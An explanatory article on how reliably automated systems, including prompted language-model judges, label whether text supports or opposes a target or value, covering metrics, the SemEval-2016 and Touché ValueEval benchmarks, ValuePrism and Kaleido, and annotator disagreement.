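# How reliable is automated judgment of whether text supports or opposes a value

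## What automated stance judgment is and how it is scored

Stance detection is the task of automatically deciding whether a text supports, opposes or takes no side on a given person, policy or claim. Political scientists use it to follow opinion about candidates and laws, and other researchers use it to track rumours. People have also applied it to values. A program labels thousands of texts, often the answers of an AI model, as for or against a statement such as "people should be free to criticise their government", and the labels are then added up into a score for the model or the collection.

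### One text, one target, one label

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, write the basic task as ŷ = f(t, u), where u is the author's text, t is the target, and the output ŷ is favor, against or neutral. Other datasets use support, oppose and none for the same labels. The target can be an entity, such as a politician, or a whole claim. A value becomes a target once someone writes it as a sentence that a text can support or oppose (a value proposition). AlDayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, use similar notation to distinguish the task from sentiment analysis, which estimates whether the emotional tone of a text is positive or negative. Stance detection always requires a target as well as a text, while sentiment analysis usually requires only the text.

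The invented sentence "The curfew is harsh but necessary" supports the curfew. A sentiment classifier would probably label it "negative" or "mixed" because of the word "harsh". A topic classifier would label it something like "public order", and would give the same label to "The curfew is harsh and pointless", which opposes the curfew. Stance also depends on the target, so the first sentence opposes the claim "the curfew should end now" and takes no stance on the sales tax.

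The label describes the stance a text expresses, which may differ from what its author privately thinks. If a press officer who loathes the curfew wrote the sentence on instruction, it would still count as support. In *Stance Detection*, Burnham (2023) says a text expresses a stance if a human reader with the relevant context would infer support. He excludes guesses about people's views on subjects their texts never discuss. AlDayel and Magdy treat such guessing as a separate task, stance prediction, which can use data on whom a user follows or retweets.

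It is easy to find real examples of text whose sentiment and stance differ. Burnham gives "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful but opposes Trump. AlDayel and Magdy quote "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race", which supports Hillary despite its gloomy tone.

Studies define the third label differently. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016), a competition on tweets, let annotators choose between "neutral" and "no clue". Annotators found real neutrality in fewer than 1% of cases, so the organisers merged the two options into "neither". Li and colleagues told their models to use "neutral" for unrelated, purely informational and ambiguous text. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses four labels, separating "irrelevant" from "neutral".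 A report that 60% of texts were neutral toward a value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study defined "neutral".

### Argument mining

Argument mining is a neighbouring field concerned with finding reasons in text. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of three increasingly difficult steps. A program first separates argumentative passages from the rest of the text. It then sorts their parts into claims (the conclusions someone wants accepted) and premises (the reasons offered for them). Finally, it classifies one statement as supporting another, attacking it or having no bearing on it.

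When the target is a claim, that final step is almost the same as stance detection, but the two tasks differ in some cases. "Burglaries fell by a third after the curfew began" is a premise for keeping the curfew, though it expresses no attitude. "I'm for the curfew" expresses a stance but is not an argument, because it gives no reason.

Pietroń and colleagues tested language models on two collections with overlapping tasks. The UKP corpus has more than 25,000 sentences on eight disputes, including abortion and the minimum wage, each labelled as an argument for, an argument against or no argument. The Args.me corpus, taken from debate websites, has only pro and con labels. GPT-5.2 matched the human label on 78.0% of UKP items and 91.9% of Args.me items. The "no argument" label probably explains a good part of the gap, since the models' most common error on UKP was to treat a non-argument as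 an argument, but the collections also differ in other ways.

### Three kinds of classifier

Burnham sorts the available systems into supervised classifiers, entailment models and prompted language models.

The usual supervised classifier today is built by fine-tuning an encoder, a network such as BERT that turns text into a list of numbers. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) describes how developers add a small classification layer to the encoder's output and train the model on stance labels. The model takes the text, usually paired with the target, and outputs a score for each label. Even when the model receives the target, its label may not depend on it. Some developers instead train a separate model for each target and give it only the text. Burnham puts the minimum training set at 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples per topic. With these examples, developers can teach the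 model context-specific knowledge, for instance that praise for the broadcaster Univision implied opposition to Trump during their feud.

An entailment model needs no examples for the new topic because its developers have already trained it to judge, in general, whether a text implies a hypothesis. The user writes the stance as a hypothesis, such as "The author of this text supports Trump," and the model estimates the probability that the text implies it. With only this hypothesis, a low probability could mean either that the text opposes Trump or that it takes no position on him. The user can add hypotheses for "opposes" and "is neutral" and choose the most probable of the three, but the result may be "supports" even when its probability is below one half. Burnham recommends trying both set-ups and rewording the hypothesis to see whether the results change. In his own test, nine rewordings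 made little difference.

A prompted language model is given plain-language instructions, the target, and the text, and it answers with a label. A model used this way to assign stance labels is often called a judge. The prompt in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) gives a one-sentence definition of stance classification, the target, and the statement, then asks for a single word, FAVOR or AGAINST. It offers no neutral option, so the model has to choose one of the two labels even when the text takes no stance.

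Burnham compared GPT-4, entailment models and fine-tuned encoders on texts about Donald Trump. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 89% of the time. A large entailment model reached 83% and a small one 56%. The best fine-tuned encoder, tested only on tweets, reached 85%. These systems date from 2023. All the figures are accuracies, which can mislead.

### Measuring whether the labels are right

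To score a classifier, researchers compare its output with reference labels, the ones that human annotators assigned. Suppose a judge labels 100 invented texts for their stance toward free criticism of the government, and the counts come out like this:

| Reference label | Judge: support | Judge: oppose | Judge: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 26 | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Oppose | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
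| Neutral | 3 | 1 | 56 | 60 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts on the diagonal, (26 + 2 + 56)/100, or 84%, even though the judge missed eight of the ten opposing texts. Five of these errors are abstentions, meaning that the judge answered "neutral" to a text that carries a stance.

Scoring each class separately exposes the failure. Precision is the share of texts the judge assigned to a class that actually belong to it. Recall is the share of texts belonging to a class that the judge assigned to it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low.

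| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Oppose | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Neutral | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones. In the invented example it is 0.68. The SemEval average uses only the support and oppose scores, which gives 0.57. Mohammad and colleagues chose it for the 2016 competition because most tweets picked at random have no stance toward a given target, so a program could get high accuracy by answering "neither" every time. In the invented example, doing so would give 60% accuracy and a SemEval average of zero. Neutral texts wrongly labeled as support or oppose still lower the average by reducing precision, but correctly labeling a text "neutral" does not directly raise it.

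Agreement measures make a different correction. Two annotators who both answer "neutral" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is calculated from how often each party uses each label. In the table it is 0.30 × 0.32 + 0.10 × 0.03 + 0.60 × 0.65, or 0.489, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.489)/0.511, about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows for missing labels and can count a disagreement between support and oppose as worse than one between support and neutral. With all disagreements weighted equally, alpha for the table is also about 0.69. Neither kappa nor alpha shows that one class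 has collapsed, with one party using its label for 10% of items and the other for only 3%.

Researchers first apply these statistics to human annotators, because reference labels are only as reliable as the annotators' agreement. Pietroń and colleagues report a kappa of 0.723 for the UKP annotators, just above the customary threshold of 0.7. They also ran models three times on identical prompts and typically found a Fleiss' kappa above 0.8 for models larger than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake in all three runs.

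### The SemEval-2016 benchmark

Much of the field's practice goes back to that 2016 competition. Mohammad and colleagues chose six targets familiar to Americans: atheism, the claim that climate change is a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, the legalization of abortion, and Donald Trump. They collected tweets that ended in a relevant hashtag, such as #HillNo, and deleted the hashtag so it would not reveal the stance. At least eight crowd workers labelled each tweet with the stance a reader could infer the writer held. A tweet that only repeated someone else's favourable view also counted as "favor".

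The organisers kept a tweet only if at least 60% of its annotators agreed, which left 4,870. Average agreement was 73.1% before this filter and 81.85% after it, with neither figure corrected for chance. In a companion paper, *A Dataset for Detecting Stance in Tweets*, Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues report that the filter discarded about a quarter of the tweets and that they also reduced the number with no stance. The benchmark's tweets are therefore easier to classify and more likely to express a stance than ordinary tweets.

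Nineteen teams entered the main task, which supplied labelled training tweets for every target except Trump. The best team scored 67.82 out of 100 on the SemEval average. The organisers' simple classifier, which used short sequences of words and characters, scored 68.98. A baseline that ignored the text and gave each tweet the most common label for its target scored 65.22, and only five teams beat it.

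The way the organisers pooled the targets explains most of this. The baseline always gives each target's most common label. On atheism, where 72.7% of test tweets are against, that label is "against", which gives an F1 of 0.84 for that class and zero for favor, an average of 0.42. On climate change the most common label is favor, so when all five targets are pooled, the baseline has many correct answers in both classes. When the score is calculated for each target and then averaged, it falls to about 0.40. A program can therefore raise its pooled score by predicting stance from how unpopular each target is.

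The dataset's best-known finding, from *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016), is that sentiment helps predict stance but does not suffice. The researchers had annotators label the tone of the same tweets, then tested how well these human tone labels alone predicted stance. For each target, they matched positive and negative to favor and against in whichever direction worked better. This method averaged 53.1 across targets, compared with 40.1 for the most-common-label baseline and 58.0 for a classifier using word and character features. It beat the baseline on four targets but scored below it on climate change, where people who share the concern tend to sound alarmed. The evidence that sentiment does not suffice is firmer than the evidence that it helps, because adding features from sentiment dictionaries to the classifier lowered its average to 56.4.

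AlDayel and Magdy later measured the association between the two sets of labels with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, and got 0.12. Pooling probably lowers that figure as well, since a positive tweet often indicates opposition when the target is atheism but support when the target is something else.

The SemEval average is still in use, but it can hide poor performance on text with no stance. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) used it to rank systems in a competition on Arabic tweets. The winner on the target "Women Driving" scored 0.899, with an accuracy of 0.858, but its macro F1 over all three classes was only 0.665. Those figures imply an F1 of about 0.20 on tweets with no stance, though the estimate is rough because there were only about 34 such tweets among the 352 in the test set. The winner would have ranked behind three of the next four teams if the competition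 had used three-class macro F1.

Li and colleagues compared current models on VAST, a set of 3,006 English test items covering hundreds of targets. GPT-5.6 reached a macro F1 of 78.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 74.5, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 79.9 after fine-tuning on the dataset. On Chinese conversations, the fine-tuned model scored lowest at 60.9, compared with 73.6 for GPT-5.6 and 72.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. The two larger models ran with their reasoning switched off and received many texts per request, so they may be able to score higher.

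Macro F1 also does not distinguish an abstention from a reversal, where the judge labels a supporting text as opposing or the other way round. In a tally of support minus opposition, a reversal shifts the result twice as far as an abstention. On those 2,584 Chinese test items, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored about one point apart in macro F1, but GPT-5.6 made 35 reversals and Claude Sonnet 5 made 101.

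## When the target is a value

A value is a vaguer target than a politician. Readers can usually tell when a tweet is about Hillary Clinton, and they agree about who she is. But two people who both believe in fairness may disagree about whether a flat tax is fair, so an annotator has to settle what the value covers before deciding which side a text takes. Writers also seldom name the values they rely on. Yeste and Rosso observe in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) that a sentence in political news can express concern for the security of society through a claim about migration.

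A single act can also serve one value and harm another. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents Kaleido, a model that lists the values relevant to everyday situations. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", it listed efficiency in favour and safety against. For honking ten times at a driver who cut in, it listed safety in favour and courtesy against. An annotator therefore has to judge a text that approves of the honking one value at a time, and may reach opposite answers for safety and courtesy.

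### Four questions about one sentence

A program that labels text for values may be measuring any of four things: whether the text mentions the value, appeals to it as a reason, describes it as fulfilled or blocked, or endorses it. For example, the value could be free speech and the text this invented sentence: "The emergency law rightly curbed free speech, and the streets are safer for it."

The sentence mentions free speech, so a keyword search would find it. It appeals to safety, not free speech, to justify the law. It describes free speech as blocked, because the law curbed it. The word "rightly" shows that the writer approves of the curb, so the sentence opposes free speech, at least in this case.

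Other sentences on the same subject give other combinations:

| Invented sentence | Mentions free speech | Appeals to it | Describes it as | Stance toward it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The emergency law rightly curbed free speech, and the streets are safer for it. | yes | no | blocked | oppose |
| The emergency law must go, because it curbs free speech. | yes | yes | blocked | support |
| Reporters can now print any slander they like about ministers. | no | no | fulfilled | oppose |
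| Parliament will debate the free speech bill on Tuesday. | yes | no | neither | neutral |

The two sentences about the emergency law both describe free speech as blocked, but they take opposite stances on it. A program that counted mentions of free speech would treat them as equal, and one that read "blocked" as "oppose" would reverse the stance of the second. Only the last column records stance in the sense used in stance detection, and its label covers only one case. Someone who defends an emergency law may still agree that people should in general be free to criticise their government, so scoring the sentence against that general proposition requires a further inference.

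### Schwartz's list

The main competitions on values in text take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In this tradition, a value is a belief about desirable goals or ways of behaving that holds across situations, guides people's choices, and ranks above or below their other values. Schwartz's refined list has 19 values, arranged in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones are in tension. Openness to change sits across from conservation (security, tradition and conformity), and self-enhancement sits across from self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature). According to *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024), researchers have replicated the scheme in more than 200 samples from 80 countries.

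Some of the distinctions between values are subtle. "Security: personal" covers a writer's worry about their own health, while "Security: societal" covers the same worry about the public's. Care for family and friends is "Benevolence: caring", but care for strangers is "Universalism: concern". Vocabulary is an unreliable guide to these distinctions. According to the task description, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, words such as "budgets" or "costs" indicate "Power: resources" only when money is an essential part of the sentence and of the reasoning behind a decision.

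### What the ValueEval labels record

Touché is a series of competitions on argumentation, and two of its tasks, both called ValueEval, supply most of the public scores for finding Schwartz's values in text. In the 2023 task, teams decided whether an argument "draws on" a value category (Touché, *Human Value Detection 2023*). *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 9,324 arguments from six sources, including religious texts, newspaper editorials and online democracy platforms. Three crowdworkers labelled each argument for 54 values, which the organisers grouped into 20 categories.

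Each argument comes with a premise, a conclusion, and a label for whether the premise is for or against the conclusion. This stance label targets the conclusion, not the value. The value label records only that the argument appeals to the value. One argument in the data calls for a ban on human cloning because identical people running around would cause trouble, and its value label is "Security: societal". *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system for this data, whose model was instructed to pick the values "most prominently reflected or opposed" in the text. An argument for keeping a tradition and an argument for abolishing it would both get the label for tradition under that instruction.

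*Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Saha and Srihari, 2023) reports that the best team in the task reached an F1 of 0.56. A BERT baseline reached 0.42, and assigning every category to every argument gave 0.26. The winning system scored 0.82 on "Universalism: nature", which has a distinctive vocabulary, but only 0.25 on "Hedonism". Zhu and colleagues later got between 0.52 and 0.58 by prompting GPT-4o, depending on how they split up the questions. They raised this to 0.69 by using a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to narrow the list of values before GPT-4o made the final choice.

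The 2024 task moved from arguments to ordinary political prose and added a second label. Its data comes from the ValuesML project, in which more than 70 value scholars annotated 2,648 news articles and party manifestos (74,231 sentences) in nine languages. They marked which values each passage refers to and whether the passage presents each one as (partially) attained or constrained. For security, "attained" means something becomes safer or healthier, and "constrained" means something thwarts safety or health.

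The task description defines an attained value as one that "is or should be attained", which merges a report that a value is fulfilled with a wish that it were. It is therefore a mistake to read these two labels as support and oppose. Yeste and Rosso report in *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) that, under the annotation guidelines, "We need to do more to protect the environment" gets the label "attained" for "Universalism: nature". The sentence endorses protecting nature but implies that too little is being done.

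The label "constrained" causes more problems. *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024* (Yunis, 2024) gives two examples that refer to "Universalism: concern". In one, relatives of people killed in the Troubles in Northern Ireland meet to mourn and campaign for justice, and the label is "attained". In the other, a speaker had hoped to get justice for dead family members and "that hasn't happened", so the label is "constrained". Both sentences support justice, but a pipeline that converted "constrained" into "oppose" would count the second speaker as an opponent of it.

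Annotators can record presence and stance together without this confusion. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people labelled 240 texts written by GPT-4o on a scale where −2 meant that the value was absent and −1, 0 and +1 gave the stance toward it. Their kappa was 0.81 both for presence alone and for presence and stance together, so adding the stance question did not lower their agreement. GPT-4o wrote those texts for tasks the researchers set, and news prose may well be harder to label.

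### Scores on the 2024 task

Teams could enter either part of the 2024 task or both. In the first part, a program had to find the values in each sentence. In the second, it had to decide whether each value was attained or constrained. Both scores are macro F1 over the 19 values.

| Entry | Finding the values | Attained or constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hierocles of Alexandria | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Arthur Schopenhauer | 0.35 | 0.83 |
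| Edward Said | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| BERT baseline | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Random baseline | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The best score for finding values was 0.39, from a large multilingual encoder that also read the two preceding sentences. The best score for attainment was 0.83, but two features of the scoring make programs look better at this task than they are.

First, the organisers scored attainment only on sentence–value pairs the human annotators had marked, so a program never had to decide which side a sentence takes on a value it had failed to find. A real pipeline has to find the value and choose the side. Counting a label as correct only when the side is also right lowers precision, recall and F1 by the same proportion. If the Arthur Schopenhauer system chose the right side for about four in five of the values it found, its F1 for getting both right would be roughly 0.8 × 0.35, or 0.28.

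The random baseline is also too low for a fair comparison. A team called Eric Fromm has a score of 0.70 for attainment, although Kiesel and colleagues note that it did not attempt that part. The instructions told such teams to enter zero for "constrained" everywhere, which amounts to answering "attained" every time. Always answering "attained" therefore probably scores about 0.70, and the best systems score 0.13 higher.

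Performance also varied widely by value. The winner scored 0.63 on "Universalism: nature" and zero on "Humility", which appears in 0.2% of sentences. It scored 0.15 on "Self-direction: thought", the freedom to develop one's own ideas. Of the 19 values, this one is probably the closest to a proposition about free criticism of the government. The Eric Fromm team, which prompted GPT-4o with the annotators' definitions and no training examples, also scored 0.15 on that value. Its overall score was 0.25.

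The organisers ran the 2023 winner on the new data without retraining it, and its F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.20. Part of the drop comes from the new data's rarer values, since a given rate of false alarms lowers precision more when true cases are scarce. But a BERT model trained on the new data scored 0.24, even though the 2023 winner had beaten BERT by 0.14 on the old data. Kiesel and colleagues conclude that value detectors are not yet robust across kinds of text. A detector's score on short arguments is therefore poor evidence of how well it will work on news or an AI model's answers.

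### What raised the scores in 2026

In four 2026 papers, Víctor Yeste and Paolo Rosso tried to improve value detection on the English version of the 2024 data, most of which is machine-translated. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, they merged "attained" and "constrained" into one label for presence, so the gains are in detecting a value, not in judging which side a text takes.

They began with an easier question, whether a sentence expresses any value at all. A fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder got an F1 of 0.73, which they take as evidence that single sentences contain enough information to learn this task. But a program that answered "yes" every time would already get an F1 of 0.67, because about 51% of the test sentences express a value, giving it a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 1.

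On the full task with 19 values, the same kind of encoder scored 0.282. The encoder gives each value a probability, and by default a program assigns the value only when its probability exceeds 0.5, which seldom happens for rare values. Lowering this cut-off to about 0.3, a level chosen on separate validation data, produced the largest single gain, raising the score to 0.315 without retraining. Combining three encoders brought it to 0.332.

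Hierarchies helped much less. One design first filters out sentences that seem to express no value and then classifies the rest. With the same input features, this two-stage system scored 0.302, below the direct classifier's 0.316, because the second stage could not recover sentences the filter had wrongly rejected. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, tried a filter based on Schwartz's broader groups of values, which did not consistently improve detection of the individual values either. Again, tuning the cut-offs helped far more, raising the score for distinguishing between socially focused and personally focused values from 0.41 to 0.57.

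A gentler use of the theory is to discourage a program from assigning values on opposite sides of the circle to the same sentence, without forbidding it. Yeste and Rosso tested this in *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026). The method made the sets of labels fit the circle slightly better and changed the output for about 2.5% of sentences, but F1 only went from 0.293 to 0.294. The researchers had chosen the settings to preserve F1, so the result shows that the method can make labels fit the circle better without lowering F1, but gives no reason to think the labels became more accurate.

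The study of context, model size and moral knowledge varied one factor at a time. Yeste and Rosso gave each model either the sentence alone or the whole document around it. They also wrote 58 short passages containing definitions, annotation advice and contrasts between similar values, and in some runs added the two passages closest in meaning to the input. The scores are macro F1:

| Model | Sentence | Sentence + passages | Document | Document + passages |
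|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base (fine-tuned) | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large (fine-tuned) | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 12B (prompted) | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (prompted) | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large 123B (prompted) | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Including the whole document raised the smaller encoder's score by 0.025 and the larger one's by 0.038, but lowered the prompted models' scores. The encoders had learned from thousands of examples how to use the extra text. Size made little difference in either group. The larger encoder did no better than the smaller one, and a 123-billion-parameter prompted model scored about the same as a 72-billion-parameter one. However, each size of prompted model came from a different developer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

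The passages about values were the only addition that raised every model's average score in every condition, by 0.013 to 0.030. To find out why, the researchers replaced the two relevant passages with two random ones from the same collection. For the smaller encoder reading whole documents, random passages raised the score from 0.285 to 0.311 and relevant ones raised it to 0.314, so almost any reminder of the definitions was enough. For Gemma on the same input, random passages added 0.001 and relevant ones 0.021. Gemma's prompt already contained one-line definitions of all 19 values, so the improvement came from advice on the particular distinction it had to make.

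Retrieved passages can also lead a model to confuse a text's topic with the values it expresses. In one article, a minister argued that sustaining living standards requires immigration. The encoder first labeled this "Benevolence: caring", then switched to the human label, "Security: societal", when given the document and two retrieved passages on societal security. Elsewhere in the article, a commissioner conceded that irregular arrivals need better handling. The encoder first gave the human label, "Conformity: rules", but the retrieved passages led it to add "Security: societal".

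None of the four papers tests a frontier model of 2026. The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most had no labelled examples, while the encoders had trained on about 45,000 sentences from the same collection. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso gave small models up to 20 examples, and the best of them, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.238. Prompt wording mattered a great deal. Without examples, Ministral 8B's score on validation data ranged from 0.087 to 0.177 across instruction styles. Current models may do considerably better, but these tests cannot show by how much.

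### ValuePrism, Kaleido and the label "either"

Sorensen and colleagues studied which values support or oppose a given action. They gathered 31,000 short situations, such as "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", from queries people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier program for making moral judgments. For each situation, they used GPT-4 to list the relevant values, rights and duties, explain why each was relevant, and label each item as supporting the action, opposing it, or doing either depending on context. For example, honesty opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being supports it. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 such items.

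Kaleido is a set of open models, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on this data. Given a situation and a value, a model outputs the probability that the value is relevant and separate probabilities for "supports", "opposes" and "either". The researchers trained it to judge relevance by using the values GPT-4 had listed for a situation as positive examples and values from other situations as negative ones. They acknowledge that the model therefore learned something closer to whether GPT-4 would have listed the value than to whether people would find it relevant.

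Three crowdworkers reviewed each item in a tenth of the dataset. All three rated the item as good for 91% of items, and all three accepted the label for its direction for 87%. When invited to add missing values, they did so only 0.35% of the time. In a second study, 613 people in the United States, recruited for their varied backgrounds, judged the items for 100 situations, and the researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups. Reviewers in the first check saw GPT-4's answer and explanation before judging them. People agree with a plausible label more easily than they arrive at it independently, so these rates probably overstate how often people labelling from scratch would have matched GPT-4.

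On 700 held-out items, reviewers accepted the direction given by the largest Kaleido model about as often as the direction given by its teacher, GPT-4 (92.6% versus 93.1%). Judging whether a value was relevant at all was harder. The researchers asked 18 people per item whether the value was relevant, and the share who said yes had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.31 with Kaleido's relevance scores. Scores in ValueEval were also much lower for finding the value than for identifying which side a sentence takes.

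The label "either" is for situations that leave out a deciding fact. In Sorensen and colleagues' example, "Leticia kisses Marco", consent is relevant but could support or oppose the kiss, because the sentence leaves out whether Marco agreed. When they added "when he doesn't agree", Kaleido's label for consent changed to "opposes". When they instead wrote that Marco was sick, health became relevant and opposed the kiss, while consent stayed "either". With only "supports" and "opposes" to choose from, a model would have to guess whether Marco agreed, and its guess would look like a finding about the text.

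"Either" also differs from the "neutral" label in stance detection. A neutral text takes no side and often has nothing to do with the target, whereas "either" means that the value bears on the action but the description does not settle the direction. A pipeline that merges the two labels cannot distinguish a text where consent is irrelevant from one where it is decisive.

Sorensen and colleagues also combined the labels into a verdict on the action as a whole, by multiplying each value's direction by its relevance and adding up the results:

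V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here a is the action, R(v|a) is the relevance of value v to it, and V(v|a) is the direction, positive for support and negative for opposition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for the white lie, honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a direction of −0.8, while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and a direction of +0.9. The products are −0.72 and +0.72, which add up to zero, the same total as for an action that involves no values. The method agreed with human moral judgments in 75.4% of cases on one collection, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 50.0%. On another, it agreed in only 48.2% of cases, against 46.7% for the most common answer.

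Neither the total nor the separate labels show a writer's stance on a value, because people often defend an action in spite of a value they hold. For example, white lies go against honesty, but a columnist who defends one doesn't necessarily oppose honesty. The same column may also say how much the columnist hates lying, and a human reader would then label it as supporting honesty.

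## How far people agree on the right label

Studies of stance detection usually treat the human labels as correct. If one in ten of those labels were wrong, a program that labeled every text correctly would score 90%, and one that repeated the annotators' mistakes would score higher.

The right label is often a matter of opinion. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, had eight people judge whether each of 2,050 statements from news articles agreed that global warming is a serious concern. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 across five rounds. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as "agree" and "neutral", but different annotators labelled "The global warming debate is over" as "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". The sentence could come from an activist who means that the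 science is settled or a sceptic who means that the scare has passed. The annotators' politics mattered slightly, with Republicans about 1.05 times as likely as the others to choose "agree".

The researchers combined the eight judgements of each statement into one label. They put human accuracy against these labels at 71%, while their BERT classifier reached 75%. BERT probably scored higher because it had learned to predict the pooled opinion, which individual annotators often disagree with, and not because it understood the statements better than people did.

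Human annotators also disagree more when a text doesn't name its target. In Burnham's collection of texts about Trump, they gave conflicting labels to 19.5% of the texts containing the word "Trump" and 34.0% of the rest.

### Checking labels against a survey

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong about what the author thinks, because they may all rely on the same misleading cue. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes earlier research in which people coding political statements relied on the party label attached to them. Coders who do this will tend to agree even when the party label misleads them.

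An independent check requires asking the people who wrote the text where they stand. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) could do this because some respondents to a repeated online survey of Americans had volunteered their Twitter handles. The researchers analysed 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of these people about Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines. For each of these four targets, they aimed for equal numbers of people whose survey answers were pro, anti and neutral.

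Five of the researchers labelled the tweets themselves, to protect the respondents' privacy. Two people labelled each tweet and a third settled disagreements. The annotators recorded whether they believed the user was pro, anti or neutral, and how confident they were. They were told to choose "very confident" only for tweets that stated a stance outright, and otherwise to make their best guess, using the user's profile picture if necessary.

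When both annotators were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet. When only one was, agreement (measured by alpha) was between 0.7 and 0.9. At least one annotator was very confident about 72% of the mask tweets but only 39% of the lockdown tweets. On the lockdown tweets where neither was very confident, alpha fell to 0.40.

The researchers then compared the labels with the survey answers, leaving out tweets where either annotator was "not at all" confident. Respondents who opposed Trump, favoured masks or vaccines, or strongly supported or opposed lockdowns almost always received the matching label. But many people with the opposite view received those labels too. Excluding neutral respondents, about 30% of the users labelled pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given an anti-mask or anti-vaccine answer in the survey, and about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump had given a pro-Trump one.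 The balanced sampling probably makes these shares higher than they would be among Twitter users at large. In the survey, 66% of respondents were pro-mask and only 15% were anti-mask.

The annotators almost never labelled neutral respondents as neutral on any of the four targets. This is partly because of how survey answers were converted into labels. Someone "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated counted as neutral, and so did someone who gave four lockdown measures the second-highest of four approval ratings. An annotator could reasonably label these people "pro". The Trump question doesn't have this problem, because "neutral" there meant being unsure of one's vote, but the annotators missed those respondents too.

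### Why the labels and the survey differed

Some people changed their minds between answering the survey and tweeting. Most of the mask surveys were in May and June 2020, while most of the tweeting began in July. Many vaccine tweets were about getting vaccinated, and some came from people who had resisted the idea when surveyed months earlier.

Joseph and colleagues found that the same person's answers in different survey waves matched considerably more often than a survey answer and a tweet label did, whatever the gap in time. Changes of mind therefore don't fully explain why tweet labels and survey answers disagree.

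Surveys and tweets also capture different things. Everyone who takes a survey gets the same question, including people who haven't decided. People often tweet after they have made up their minds, and they may be talking about only one part of a complicated subject. Of the lockdown tweets, 6.4% mentioned homeschooling, mostly because exhausted parents were complaining about it. One respondent had retweeted a report that staying home with children is more stressful than going to work. Many such parents still supported lockdowns on public health grounds, so two annotators could easily agree that a tired parent was "anti-lockdown" and both be wrong about the parent's view of the policy.

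When labels and survey answers conflicted, the label was usually more liberal. The researchers point out that Twitter's users lean left, which may affect the opinions people are willing to post there. The same pattern would appear if the five annotators all tended to read unclear tweets as liberal, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Finally, both annotators and respondents made errors. Annotators had to guess a stance from tweets that were barely related to the target, such as a retweet of a friend selling homemade masks. Some respondents may have entered a Twitter handle that wasn't theirs. The researchers removed obvious cases, including accounts with more than 100,000 followers, but could not be sure they had found them all.

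### The author's attitude and the text's stance

Whether the homeschooling label is a mistake depends on what the annotator was supposed to judge. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a writer's private view an "attitude" and use "stance" for what is generally a public statement. They argue that researchers should pay more attention to the person who wrote the message, and that most studies label single messages only because information about users is hard to get.

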